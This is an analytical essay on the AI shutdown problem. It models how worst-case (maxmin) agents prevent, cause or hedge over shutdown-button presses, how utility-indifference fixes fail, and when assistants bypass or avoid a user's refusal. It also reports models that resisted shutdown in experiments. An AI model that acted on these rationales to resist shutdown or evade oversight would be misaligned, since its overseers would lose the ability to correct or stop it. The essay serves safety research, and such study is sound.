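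For an agent that would rather be shut down, the worst case is instead the lowest chance that the button is pressed, so it acts on that chance. If U is worth 0, P is worth 100 and Leave gives a press chance of 0.1 to 0.6, the agent will give up as much as 85 units to raise the chance to 0.95. The midpoint agent would give up at most 60. Unpredictable humans therefore strengthen the agent's existing motive, whether that is to prevent the press or to cause it.

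If the agent is equally unsure about everything, its motive to interfere weakens slightly. In the epsilon-contamination model, e is the weight the agent gives to the possibility that its best estimate is completely wrong. Suppose each state determines whether each action would lead to a press. An action with an estimated press chance of x then has a highest press chance of (1 − e)x + e. With estimates of 0.1 for Leave and 0.01 for Prevent, and e = 0.2, the highest chances are 0.28 and 0.208. The agent will give up 7.2 units to interfere, compared with 9 if it fully trusted its estimates. The incentive shrinks by a factor of 1 − e and vanishes at e = 1, where the agent becomes a pure maximin agent and every action could end in a press.

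Operators could try to apply this by being predictable about when they will press the button and using hidden monitors and backup switches to keep the agent uncertain about whether interference would succeed. However, the ranges are the agent's own, and a capable agent could narrow them by probing the system. A software agent also probably knows more about what happens when it edits a shutdown script than about what a group of people will decide, which is the opposite of what safety calls for. Ellsberg pointed out that rules like this favour familiar courses of action, and Prevent might well be the familiar one here.

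### Hedging over the button

The rule gives stranger results when U and P are both ambiguous and each does well where the other does badly. For example, an agent might run a city's water supply and care about the water, not about itself. In state 1 its model of the system is right, and only the agent can keep the water clean. In state 2 its model is wrong, and only the human operators can. The agent puts the chance of state 1 between 0.25 and 0.75. U is worth 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, written (100, 0), and P is worth (0, 100).

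U and P each score 25, so the agent is indifferent between them. But if the button is pressed with a known chance x, the agent's expected utility is 100(1 − x) in state 1 and 100x in state 2. Under Leave, x is g = 0.1, so these are 90 and 10. The lowest expected utility comes when state 1 has a chance of 0.25, which gives Leave a score of 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30. Under Cause, x is h = 0.5, so the score is 50 whatever the chance of state 1, just as a coin toss protects a bettor from the unknown urn. The agent therefore prefers Cause and tries to bring about the press.

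Better Chances doesn't allow this, because an agent with no preference between U and P should also have no preference about how likely each one is. The violation gets worse if we add 4 to U in both states. U then scores 29, so the agent prefers U to P. Suppose also that Prevent would rule out a button press.

| Action | Press chance | Expected utility in state 1 | Expected utility in state 2 | Score |
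|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0 | 104 | 4 | 29 |
| Leave | 0.1 | 93.6 | 13.6 | 33.6 |
| Cause | 0.5 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The agent would choose U over P if either were certain, yet it will give up as much as 18.4 units to make P more likely. This violates even the weaker version of Better Chances that Thorstad uses, which says that a higher chance of something at least as good is never worse. The First Theorem, which would imply that the agent chooses Prevent, does not apply here, but the agent still interferes with the button.

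Under each prior, an action's expected utility is linear in x, and the agent's score for the action is the lowest of these expected utilities. As x rises, the score can therefore rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise. An agent that is sure to stay on wants at least a small chance of a press if P has a higher expected utility than U under the prior that is worst for U. In the table, that prior gives state 1 a chance of 0.25, so U's expected utility is 29 and P's is 75.

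The agent sometimes has a positive reason to choose Leave, because its score can peak between Prevent and Cause. With U again at (100, 0) and f, g and h set to 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, Leave scores 50 while Prevent and Cause each score 27.5, so the agent will give up to 22.5 units to keep the button as it is. No expected utility maximiser in Thornley's model can strictly prefer Leave to both, since its score runs in a straight line from Prevent to Cause.

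This looks like what designers want, but it happens only because the humans are as likely as not to press. If they became more relaxed and the chance fell to 0.1, the agent would try to push it back up. If they found a fault and the chance rose to 0.9, it would try to bring it down. The agent values the humans as a source of randomness, whereas the point of a shutdown button is to give effect to their judgement. (Humans who are likelier to press in state 2 than in state 1 are worth more to the agent than a coin, which gives it a reason to defer to them.)

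The agent may be able to hedge without the humans. Let f, g and h be 0, 0.1 and 1. Prevent and Cause score 25 each and Leave scores 30, but tossing a fair coin to decide between Prevent and Cause scores 50. If the agent can treat the coin toss as an action, it will always interfere with the button, even though it ranks both Prevent and Cause below Leave.

### Whether the state or the press comes first

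All this assumes that the agent thinks of the state as settled before the button press, an order built into Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the assumption makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser but rules out some plausible forms of ambiguity aversion. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that randomising before the state is realised may hedge only in advance. Once the coin has landed, the bettor holds an ordinary bet on one colour and is as exposed to the unknown urn as before.

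Suppose the water agent imagines the press being settled first. In the second version of the example, it scores U at 29 and P at 25, then averages the two using the known chance of a press. It now chooses Prevent, which scores 29, over Leave at 28.6 and Cause at 27. When an agent averages in this order, Better Chances holds for every U and P, ambiguous or not, and so does the First Theorem's conclusion. Two agents with the same goals and priors can therefore interfere with the button in opposite directions because they imagine the same events in a different order.

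Thornley's conditions don't settle which order is right. Backward Induction requires the agent to predict what each action leads to, but doesn't specify whether to score U and P separately before combining them. An agent that plans by averaging the values it assigns to each possible next situation would treat the press as coming first.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) provides some evidence about which order people use. More than 400 people were given bets on the colour of a chip drawn from one of two bags. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip. The other held two chips of unknown colours, but paid €10.20 for a win instead of €10. When people chose a colour and made a single choice between the bags, about half preferred the known one. Other groups made either one choice for each colour or six choices in all, and a die roll selected the one that counted. Someone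 who picks the unknown bag for both colours then has an even chance of winning whatever it holds. In these groups only 25% to 29% consistently chose the known bag, which suggests that about half of the ambiguity-averse people behaved as if they were hedging.

Rolling the die before anyone chose, rather than after the chips were drawn, made little difference. In a follow-up, Baillon and colleagues filled the unknown bag after the die roll, which some theories imply should remove the hedge, but people still showed less ambiguity aversion than when they made a single choice. People who made only one choice didn't seem to randomize in their heads, although that would also have hedged their bets. So many people seem to hedge when someone else supplies the randomness, whatever the order of events. An artificial agent that learned from human choices might do the same, but this is a guess.

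### Utility indifference

Hedging also creates a difficulty for one of the oldest proposed solutions to the shutdown problem. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator that can destroy it. A capable system that planned to defect would first make sure the detonator couldn't be used. But if the system were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably skip this step, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The operators could then destroy it.

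Armstrong's method doesn't require anyone to understand the system's goals. It applies to all possible worlds that share the same history up to some event, such as a press of the shutdown button. In the worlds where the event happens, the method subtracts their average utility and adds the average utility of the worlds where the event doesn't happen. Both groups then have the same average utility, so the system gains nothing by changing the chance of the event. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong extends the idea to agents whose goals will be changed. Such an agent pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

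Soares and colleagues use a version that adds a correction to the shutdown utility for each action. The correction is the utility the agent expects from that action if nobody presses the button, minus the utility it expects if someone does. They prove that the agent will then not sacrifice any of its ordinary goal to change the probability that someone presses the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020) shows how exactly the payoffs before and after the button press have to balance. A simulated agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which it makes electric cars. In any period, it can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. If each electric car earns 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press. If each earns 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier one, and at exactly 2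 it doesn't lobby. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the right balance itself when the button is pressed, so nobody has to build it in beforehand.

For an expected utility maximiser, balancing works because a mixture of two things worth v is also worth v. A maxmin agent values hedging, so it can score a mixture higher than either part, even when the parts score the same. In the first version of the water example, U and P both score 25, so the correction is zero. The agent still scores Leave at 30 and Cause at 50, so it prefers to cause a press. In the second version, the correction adds 4 to P in both states to bring it level with U at 29. Prevent then scores 29, Leave 34 and Cause 54, so the agent will give up as much as 20 units to cause a press, compared with 18.4 without the correction.

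A stricter correction would make the agent indifferent whatever its priors. If the correction makes P worth as much as U in each state separately, the utility in each state is the same whatever the chance of a press. In the first version, this means adding 100 to P in state 1 and subtracting 100 in state 2. Armstrong's original method comes close to this, because it balances each possible history on its own. But Armstrong also proves that an agent can balance together any histories that it can't yet tell apart, and refine the calculation later without making the earlier one wrong. That proof relies on a single probability function, and a maxmin agent still has a reason to interfere when the two states are balanced together.

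Balancing each state separately would also remove the incentive to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because a press on tails would be worth what tails is worth anyway. But the correction is hard to define. Once the arm exists, there are no worlds in which the coin lands tails and the button stays unpressed, so there is no average to take. Armstrong foresaw this sort of problem, in which the calculation divides zero by zero, so he preferred events such as quantum measurements, whose chances stay fixed. With a button that people control, the agent would have to work out what would have happened on tails if nobody had pressed. Soares and colleagues also suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might help. Their other complaint would remain even with separate balancing. The agent won't give up anything to make sure the machines it builds obey the button,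 because the correction still cancels the value of whatever those machines do after a press.

The literature on indifference mostly assumes expected utility. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent knows the true model of its world, and add that if its own model differs, the calculations must use the agent's model. A maxmin agent has no single model to use. *Human Control* (2023) judges solutions to a shutdown problem by the human's expected utility, and assumes that the utility function already includes any risk aversion. That is reasonable for risk, but the utility function can't include ambiguity aversion in the same way, because Ellsberg's bets all have the same two prizes.

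Armstrong defends the assumption in the 2015 paper by noting that any agent can be modelled as maximising some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. This is true, but it doesn't make the balancing work. To describe the water agent as an expected utility maximiser, we would have to let the value of clean water depend on what would have happened in the other state. The designers would then need to balance that utility function instead of the one they wrote.

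### Fixing the weights

Another way to remove the hedge is to stop the agent's actions from affecting the weights on U and P. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them. It gives wristbands to everyone, including teenagers, so that it can serve more drinks. They propose basing the reward for a drink on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked for identification. The robot can't influence this, so it goes back to giving wristbands only to people it believes are old enough.

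By the same principle, an agent could score every action as if the chance of a press were g, the chance of a press when it leaves the button alone. In the first version of the water example, all three actions then score 30. This works for both a maxmin agent and an expected utility maximiser, because no action can improve the hedge. If interference uses up any resources in every state, the agent strictly prefers Leave. Thornley's Neutrality+, which gives every possible run length the same weight whatever its probability, protects the button for a similar reason. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that their remedy is unsuitable when people want to control the agent through the event itself, since the agent responds to an imaginary version of it.

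Benavoli and colleagues re-prove Thornley's result on the assumption that the value of following a shutdown instruction and the value of doing the task add together. They then let the value of shutting down depend on what the human has said, and give obedience strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This rule deals directly with an agent that has received an instruction, but it is less clear that it stops an agent from influencing which instruction it gets. If the agent would obey either instruction, obedience gives it no reason to prefer one, so its choice among Prevent, Leave and Cause depends on the task, which is the source of its reason to hedge. To prevent this, the designers would have to count influencing the human as disobedience, which raises Thornley's doubts about teaching an agent what counts as manipulation.

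### Indifference and sane bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a short proof published online, argues that any kind of indifference has a drawback. It concerns two conditions that we might want an agent to meet with respect to some event, such as a press of the shutdown button.

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
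- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

An agent that violates weak indifference may be willing to give something up to change the chance of the event. No agent can always meet both conditions without circular preferences.

In the example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges a small fee to carry a bet against that country.

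| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Once the courier's destination is fixed, sane betting requires the agent to bet against the country he visits. But whichever side wins, a bet on Southland pays 0.1 more if he carries it to Southland, so weak indifference requires the agent to send him there. Likewise, it requires the agent to send him to Northland with a bet on Northland. Following these preferences in turn takes the agent from the first row to the second, third and fourth, and back to the first.

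A maxmin agent's preferences can't be circular, so it must break one of the conditions. Which one depends on how much it trusts its estimates. Suppose the agent takes the chances in the table as its best estimate and gives weight e to the possibility that they are completely wrong. It scores each bet on the courier's hosts at 0.1(1 − e), and each bet against them at 0.8(1 − e) − 0.1e. If e is below 0.875, it bets sanely and breaks weak indifference, like an expected utility maximiser. If e is above 0.875, it meets weak indifference in this example but bets on the side that will probably lose. At 0.875, it is indifferent among all four actions and breaks both conditions.

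Utility indifference leads an agent to accept very bad bets. In the proof's example, an agent of the kind Soares and colleagues describe accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and destroys a million if someone presses it, even if a press is very likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke note the same effect but consider it useful. An agent whose reward is fixed if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, so designers can use the method to make an agent behave as if some event could never happen.

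Sane pure bets is also more objectionable than its name suggests. In a comment on the proof, one reader describes an AI system that could increase human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the system and never want to shut it down. If a press of the shutdown button is almost equally unlikely either way, and the virus gets results sooner, the condition favours the virus, because it compares actions that make a press equally likely without considering how they do so.

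The recommendation drawn from the proof is to look for agents that violate one of its conditions in clear and limited ways. An agent that scores every action as if the probability of the button being pressed were g is a reasonable candidate. It bets sensibly whenever its options leave that probability at g, because its weights are then correct. It goes wrong only when all its options move the probability away from g. For example, if every way of finishing a job would alarm the operators, the agent would still bet as if the probability were g.

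## Deferring to humans and responding to a shutdown request

An agent with a set of priors has to revise them as it learns, including when it learns that a human wants it to stop. An expected utility maximiser updates its single probability function by Bayes' rule. Maxmin agents have no agreed equivalent. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, found little consensus about how to extend Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to choices made over time. The choice of updating rule matters for shutdown because it affects whether the agent prefers to hear from a human.

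### Updating a set of priors

The most common method is to update prior by prior. When new evidence arrives, the agent drops every probability function in its set that assigned the evidence probability zero and conditions the rest on the evidence. It then ranks its options by their lowest expected utility over the updated set.

This can leave the agent less sure than it was before. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss is fair on its own, but the second may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match or always differ. Before seeing anything, the agent gives the second toss a 0.5 chance of heads. Once it has seen the first toss, whether heads or tails, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening dilation. *When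 Ignorance is Bliss*, by the same researchers, gives a more general case in which an agent knows the exact probability of an event but has no idea of it after making an observation, whatever it observes.

Dilation is not a mistake, since the agent never knew how the tosses were linked, and its ignorance began to matter only when it saw one of them. But dilation can make an agent that uses a worst-case rule reverse its choice about shutdown. Let U be worth 1 if the second toss is heads and 0 if it is tails, and let P be worth 0.4 for certain. Let the chance of a button press be 0.1 under Prevent, 0.5 under Leave and 0.9 under Cause. If the agent chooses before seeing the first toss, U has a worst-case expected value of 0.5, so Prevent is best, at 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.49. If it sees the first toss before choosing, that value falls to 0 whether the toss is heads or tails, so the agent tries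 to cause its shutdown instead of trying to prevent it.

In advance, the agent values choosing Cause at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, so it will give up as much as 0.08 to avoid seeing the first toss. An expected utility maximiser that trusts itself to update correctly never gives up anything to avoid free information.

### When plans and later choices conflict

Evidence can also disrupt a plan by removing a hedge. In an example from *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011), an urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown ratio, and one ball is drawn. The agent can wait or take a safe option, worth 1 if the ball is green and 0.5 otherwise. If it waits, it gets 1 if the ball is green. Otherwise, it learns that the ball is not green and bets on amber or blue, with a win worth 1.

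The best plan is to wait and bet on blue, because blue and green together have a known chance of 2/3. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the chance of amber is at least 1/3, so it bets on amber. Waiting and then betting on amber is worth only 1/3 in advance, since there may be no green balls. An agent that foresees this switch therefore takes the safe option, worth 1/2, although it would have preferred to commit to blue.

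Siniscalchi calls this consistent planning, in which the agent picks at each point the best plan among those it will actually follow. Consistent planning refines backward induction by adding a rule for ties. It meets Thornley's Backward Induction condition, which requires only that the agent predict its next choice and use the prediction, so conflicts of this kind don't exempt a maxmin agent from the First Theorem. An agent that wrongly expected to stick to blue would violate the condition, but only because it predicts its own choices badly, which wouldn't stop it from interfering with the shutdown button.

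Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie who picks the worst prior in the set. The agent's original plan is right if the bookie must pick before the evidence arrives, while updating prior by prior is right if the bookie can pick after seeing it. A maxmin agent that plans and then updates prior by prior has switched from the first game to the second.

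They also identify a condition, rectangularity, that removes the conflict. A set of priors is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the evidence from one prior with the probabilities given each piece of evidence from others always produces a prior already in the set. For the two coin tosses, a rectangular set would have to include a prior on which the second toss is certain to be tails. U would then score 0 from the start, and the agent would seek shutdown both before and after seeing the first toss. It would be consistent, but only by discarding its knowledge that the second toss is fair.

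Knox prefers instead to drop the assumption that the agent ignores what would have happened if the evidence had been different. An agent that still counted its possible win on green would carry on and bet on blue. This is attractive for an investor but less clearly so for an agent with a shutdown button, because an agent that sticks to its earlier plan may also stick to a plan for dealing with the humans.

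### The off-switch game

A human's objection is also evidence, and according to a well-known argument, an uncertain agent should want to hear it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting is worth v, which only the human knows, and switching off is worth 0.

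Suppose the human allows the action exactly when v is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot then never does better by acting at once or switching itself off. What it gains by deferring, compared with the better of those two, is the smaller of

E[v | v > 0] × Pr(v > 0) and E[−v | v < 0] × Pr(v < 0).

The first is what the robot would lose by never acting, and the second is what it would lose by always acting. If the robot thinks v might be positive or negative, both losses are above zero, so it strictly prefers to defer. This holds even if it is very confident that the action is good, although it then gains very little by deferring.

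The result depends on the link between the human's answer and v. If the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning, deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about v is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and π(v) is the chance that the human allows an action worth v, the gain from deferring is

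σ² × E[π′(v)] − |μ| × Pr(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's answers track v. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. So a robot that is confident and doubts the human will not defer, which is sometimes the right choice. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

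### Neth's objection

The argument assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that we may want agents that give special weight to worst cases or that don't need precise probabilities. Such agents sometimes refuse free information, and an agent that would rather not learn what its user wants has no reason to defer. Neth adds that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes in its own updating. Even a small chance of such mistakes can make it rational to refuse information.

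For a maxmin agent, the strength of this objection depends on whether the human makes mistakes. Suppose first that the human never does. Deferring then gives v, the same as acting, in states where the action is good, and 0, the same as switching off, in states where it is bad. Since deferring is at least as good as either alternative in every state, it is at least as good overall by Gilboa and Schmeidler's monotonicity axiom, however wide the set of priors. If every prior gives some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad, the agent strictly prefers to defer.

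Dilation also does no harm here. Neth points out that deferring differs from listening and then choosing, because a robot that defers has to follow the answer. If the human is infallible, though, both lead to the same choice. After a "no", the action is bad under every remaining prior, so even a robot free to ignore the answer would follow it.

"Never errs" is a strong condition because it requires the human to be right about the facts as well as rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a perfectly rational human lacks information that the AI has. In one example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern.

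| System | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This is worth 1 on average when all four cases are equally likely. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A maxmin agent has the same reason not to ask about legacy code. Acting gives 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while asking gives 0 and −1. Acting is at least as good in both states, so monotonicity now favours bypassing the human.

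### A human who may be wrong

Neth's main example involves an assistant that may book its user an expensive hotel. It thinks the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. There is a 0.9 chance that the user would benefit, by 45 on average, and a 0.1 chance that the user would lose out, by 5 on average. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

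0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

Deferring to an infallible user is worth 40.5, slightly more than booking at once, but the advantage disappears when the user's error rate e exceeds about 1.2%. An assistant that is sure e is 0.01 values deferring at 40.09, so it asks. A maxmin assistant that considers any e from 0 to 0.05 possible values deferring at its worst case, 38.45, so it books without asking.

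The maxmin assistant books without asking partly because a 5% error rate is high. An expected utility maximiser that used the midpoint, 0.025, would book too. But ambiguity alone can also change the decision. If e is anywhere from 0 to 0.02, an expected utility maximiser that uses the midpoint, 0.01, asks, while the maxmin assistant scores deferring at 39.68 and books without asking.

Almost all the loss comes from the human wrongly refusing good actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. In the hotel example, each percentage point of wrongful refusals lowers the value of deferring by 0.405, and each point of wrongful approvals by only 0.005. The risk that the user would approve a bad booking therefore has little effect on the choice of an assistant that is confident in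 its plan. It bypasses the user to avoid a mistaken refusal, but a shutdown button exists so that the user can refuse.

The maxmin assistant might still hear the answer, perhaps because the user speaks up first. If it is then free to book anyway, booking after a "no" is better than not booking only under a prior whose error rate e is above the same threshold of about 1.2%.

| Assistant's range for e | Score for deferring (booking at once scores 40) | Before asking | Score for booking after a "no" | After a "no" |
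|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 exactly | 40.09 | asks | −0.8 | obeys |
| 0 to 0.05 | 38.45 | books without asking | −5 | obeys |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 38.45 | books without asking | 2.8 | books anyway |

The assistant in the middle row behaves in a way that no expected utility maximiser would. Before the user answers, its worst case is an unreliable user who would block a good booking. After a "no", its worst case is a reliable user who is telling it that the booking is bad. So it obeys a refusal, but it would give up as much as 1.55 to avoid hearing one. Any range that contains the threshold has this effect. Neth's objection is correct in this case, and it matters for shutdown because an agent like this would do well on tests of whether it complies with requests and still have a motive to stop people from making those requests.

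Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by suggesting research on robots whose behaviour is robust to a range of possible human policies. If robustness means preparing for the worst policy in that range, it can make a robot less likely to defer, as the hotel example shows.

### Doubts about the action itself

So far only the user's reliability has been ambiguous. Suppose the assistant is also unsure how to model the user's tastes, and adds a second prior on which the booking's value is uniformly distributed from −60 to 40. Under that prior, deferring is worth 0.4 × (1 − e) × 20 − 0.6 × e × 30 = 8 − 26e. With e again between 0 and 0.05, the scores are as follows.

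| Prior for the booking's value | Booking at once | Deferring, at its worst | Not booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 38.45 | 0 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Lowest | −10 | 6.7 | 0 |

The assistant now defers, and it would keep deferring until the highest error rate it considered possible reached about 31%. Above that, it would choose not to book, so it never books without the user's approval. If the user says no and the assistant is free to ignore the answer, it scores booking at −30 and obeys, so its later choice matches its plan.

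Uncertainty alone explains much of this deference. An expected utility maximiser that gave the two priors equal weight would defer up to an error rate of about 28%. The two rules differ more when the agent is fairly confident in the first prior. With 90% of its weight on that prior, the expected utility maximiser would defer only up to 5.7%, whereas the maxmin agent would still defer up to 31% as long as the second prior remained in its set. Pessimistic agents that defer to a human mentor rely on much the same effect.

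A worst-case agent is therefore deferential if it mainly doubts its own plans and evasive if it mainly doubts the human. A designer would want it to have wide ranges for the value of its actions and narrow ranges for human error. The drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out for their own robot, is that an agent with too little confidence in its evaluations is ineffective. They assume that the robot loses nothing by asking. If asking does involve a loss, the two-prior assistant will give up as much as 6.7 to ask, compared with 0.5 for a single-prior assistant with an infallible user, and it will ask about a great many things.

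### A request as evidence of danger

Thorstad uses the idea that humans provide evidence to criticize Thornley's First Theorem. He argues that the theorem describes agents that nobody has yet asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, because its preference given a command differs from its unconditional preference. Similarly, an agent that would rather stay on may prefer to shut down once a human has asked it to.

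Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model in which a human may send a shutdown request before the agent chooses among Prevent, Leave and Cause. The request is evidence that something is badly wrong, so the agent should assign a higher probability to a catastrophe if it carries on. The request also gives the agent something new to care about. An agent that respects human preferences won't be indifferent between obeying and evading a request, so it will violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

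The first effect is especially strong for a worst-case agent. Suppose that shutting down is worth 0, and that staying on is worth 10 if there is no disaster and −1,000 if the agent is about to cause one. The agent puts the chance of disaster between 0.0001 and 0.002, and humans send a shutdown request with probability 0.9 if a disaster is coming and 0.1 if not. Before any request, the agent values staying on at 7.98. After a request, the highest chance of disaster rises to about 0.018, the value of staying on falls to −7.9, and the agent prefers to shut down. An expected utility maximiser that started from the midpoint of the range would still value staying on at 0.5 after the request, and would resist.

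The maxmin agent also prefers a future in which humans can send requests and it obeys them (scoring 8.78) to one in which they can't (7.98). But this preference changes if the agent is unsure how often humans raise false alarms.

| | False alarms: 0.1 | False alarms: 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No requests possible | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| Requests possible, and the agent obeys | 8.78 | 4.79 |
| Staying on after a request | −7.9 | −7.9 |

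In the right-hand column, the agent obeys every request but will give up as much as 3.19 to prevent one from arriving, just as the assistant avoided hearing a "no". Thorstad's model cannot represent this behavior because the human moves before the agent. Yet his version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests.

The absence of a shutdown request is also evidence. If false alarms have a known probability of 0.1 and no request comes, the maxmin agent's score for staying on rises from 7.98 to about 9.8. The agent then has a slightly stronger motive to stop anyone pressing the button later, and the First Theorem describes it well. So Thorstad's criticism limits the theorem to agents that have had no request, which is most agents most of the time.

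### How far Thornley's answer goes

Thornley's worry that a trained aversion to manipulation may be too narrow or too weak is a good answer to the second half of Thorstad's criticism, though Thornley wrote before that criticism appeared. An agent also has to learn to respect shutdown requests, and it might learn to obey the words "shut down" without learning to leave people free to use them. It might also obey in ordinary cases but not when it has unusually much to gain by continuing. Thorstad replies that designers need to train a specific aversion to manipulation only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop, and that an agent that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that would do those things.

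Thornley's answer doesn't address the first half. An agent will treat a shutdown request as a warning, even without an aversion to manipulation, if it believes that humans tend to know when something is wrong and regards what they are worried about as bad. The second condition is the doubtful one. If a fact-discovering agent cares only about facts, it may learn from a request that humans expect a disaster without gaining any reason to expect that it will discover fewer facts. No decision rule can make up for this, because even an agent that guards against the worst case uses its own utility function to judge what is worst.

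Thorstad asks whether the theorems show that catastrophe is likely, and he is right that they don't without further assumptions about what agents believe and value. But Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, and a plausible account of how the agent would react to a warning doesn't provide that.

Experiments give each of them some support. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when Google DeepMind researchers told them how to comply, or told them that the shutdown was meant to replace them with a more capable system. That looks more like confusion about instructions than a stable preference for staying on. But Benavoli and colleagues note that most models in Schlatter's tests resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over other instructions, than when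 it was in the user's message. A model that had learned to respect requests to stop in general should not be less obedient when the request carries more authority.

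## Whether worst-case reasoning treats shutdown as a catastrophe

How hard an agent that guards against the worst case tries to avoid shutdown depends on where shutdown ranks among the outcomes it thinks possible. If shutdown ranks last, the agent will give up a lot to rule it out. If something worse could happen while the agent is running, it cares much less about the shutdown button and may even prefer to be off. The numbers below follow from the definitions unless a source is named.

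### Where shutdown ranks

Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0. The agent's best estimate is that there is a 1% chance of a press if it leaves the button alone. It follows the epsilon-contamination rule, which gives weight e to an option's worst state and the rest to the best estimate, with e = 0.2. Each state settles whether someone presses the button, so the press is one of the things the best estimate might be wrong about. (If the agent knew that the chance was exactly 1% in every state, it would score Leave at 99, like an expected utility maximiser.)

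Suppose first that nothing worse than shutdown can happen, and that the agent is sure to get 100 if it keeps running. It scores Leave at 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 0 = 79.2. Ruling out a press raises the score to 100, so the agent will give up as much as 20.8 to do it, whereas an expected utility maximiser would give up at most 1. But halving the chance of a press raises the score only to 79.6, so the agent will give up at most 0.4 for that, which is less than the 0.5 an expected utility maximiser would give up.

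Only 0.8 of the 20.8 comes from making the press less likely, and the other 20 comes from removing the state in which it happens. An agent that thinks every way of preventing a press might fail can't remove that state, so it will give up just under 0.8 at most. Its fixation therefore does no harm as long as it recognises that no prevention is certain. As with pure maximin, the danger is that the agent treats a rare failure as impossible.

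The next case adds a disaster worth −1,000, which is too unlikely under the best estimate to affect the average. The table gives the agent's scores with and without this possibility.

| What the agent thinks possible | Leave | Press chance halved | Press ruled out | Certain shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing worse than shutdown | 79.2 | 79.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Disaster, whether or not the agent is running | −120.8 | −120.4 | −120 | −200 |
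| Disaster, but only while the agent is running | −120.8 | −120.4 | −120 | 0 |

Once a disaster is possible, making sure the shutdown button isn't pressed is worth only 0.8 to the agent, slightly less than it is worth to an expected utility maximiser. Every option that might keep the agent running has the same worst state, which lowers each score by 200, so it doesn't change how those options compare.

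If shutdown would also rule out the disaster, the agent prefers certain shutdown and will give up as much as 120.8 to get it. Here too it wants certainty, because with a 99% chance of shutdown the disaster could still happen in the remaining 1%. That option scores 0.8 × 1 − 200 = −199.2, which is worse than leaving the button alone. The agent therefore keeps working and mildly resists a press until it can guarantee its own shutdown, and then switches itself off.

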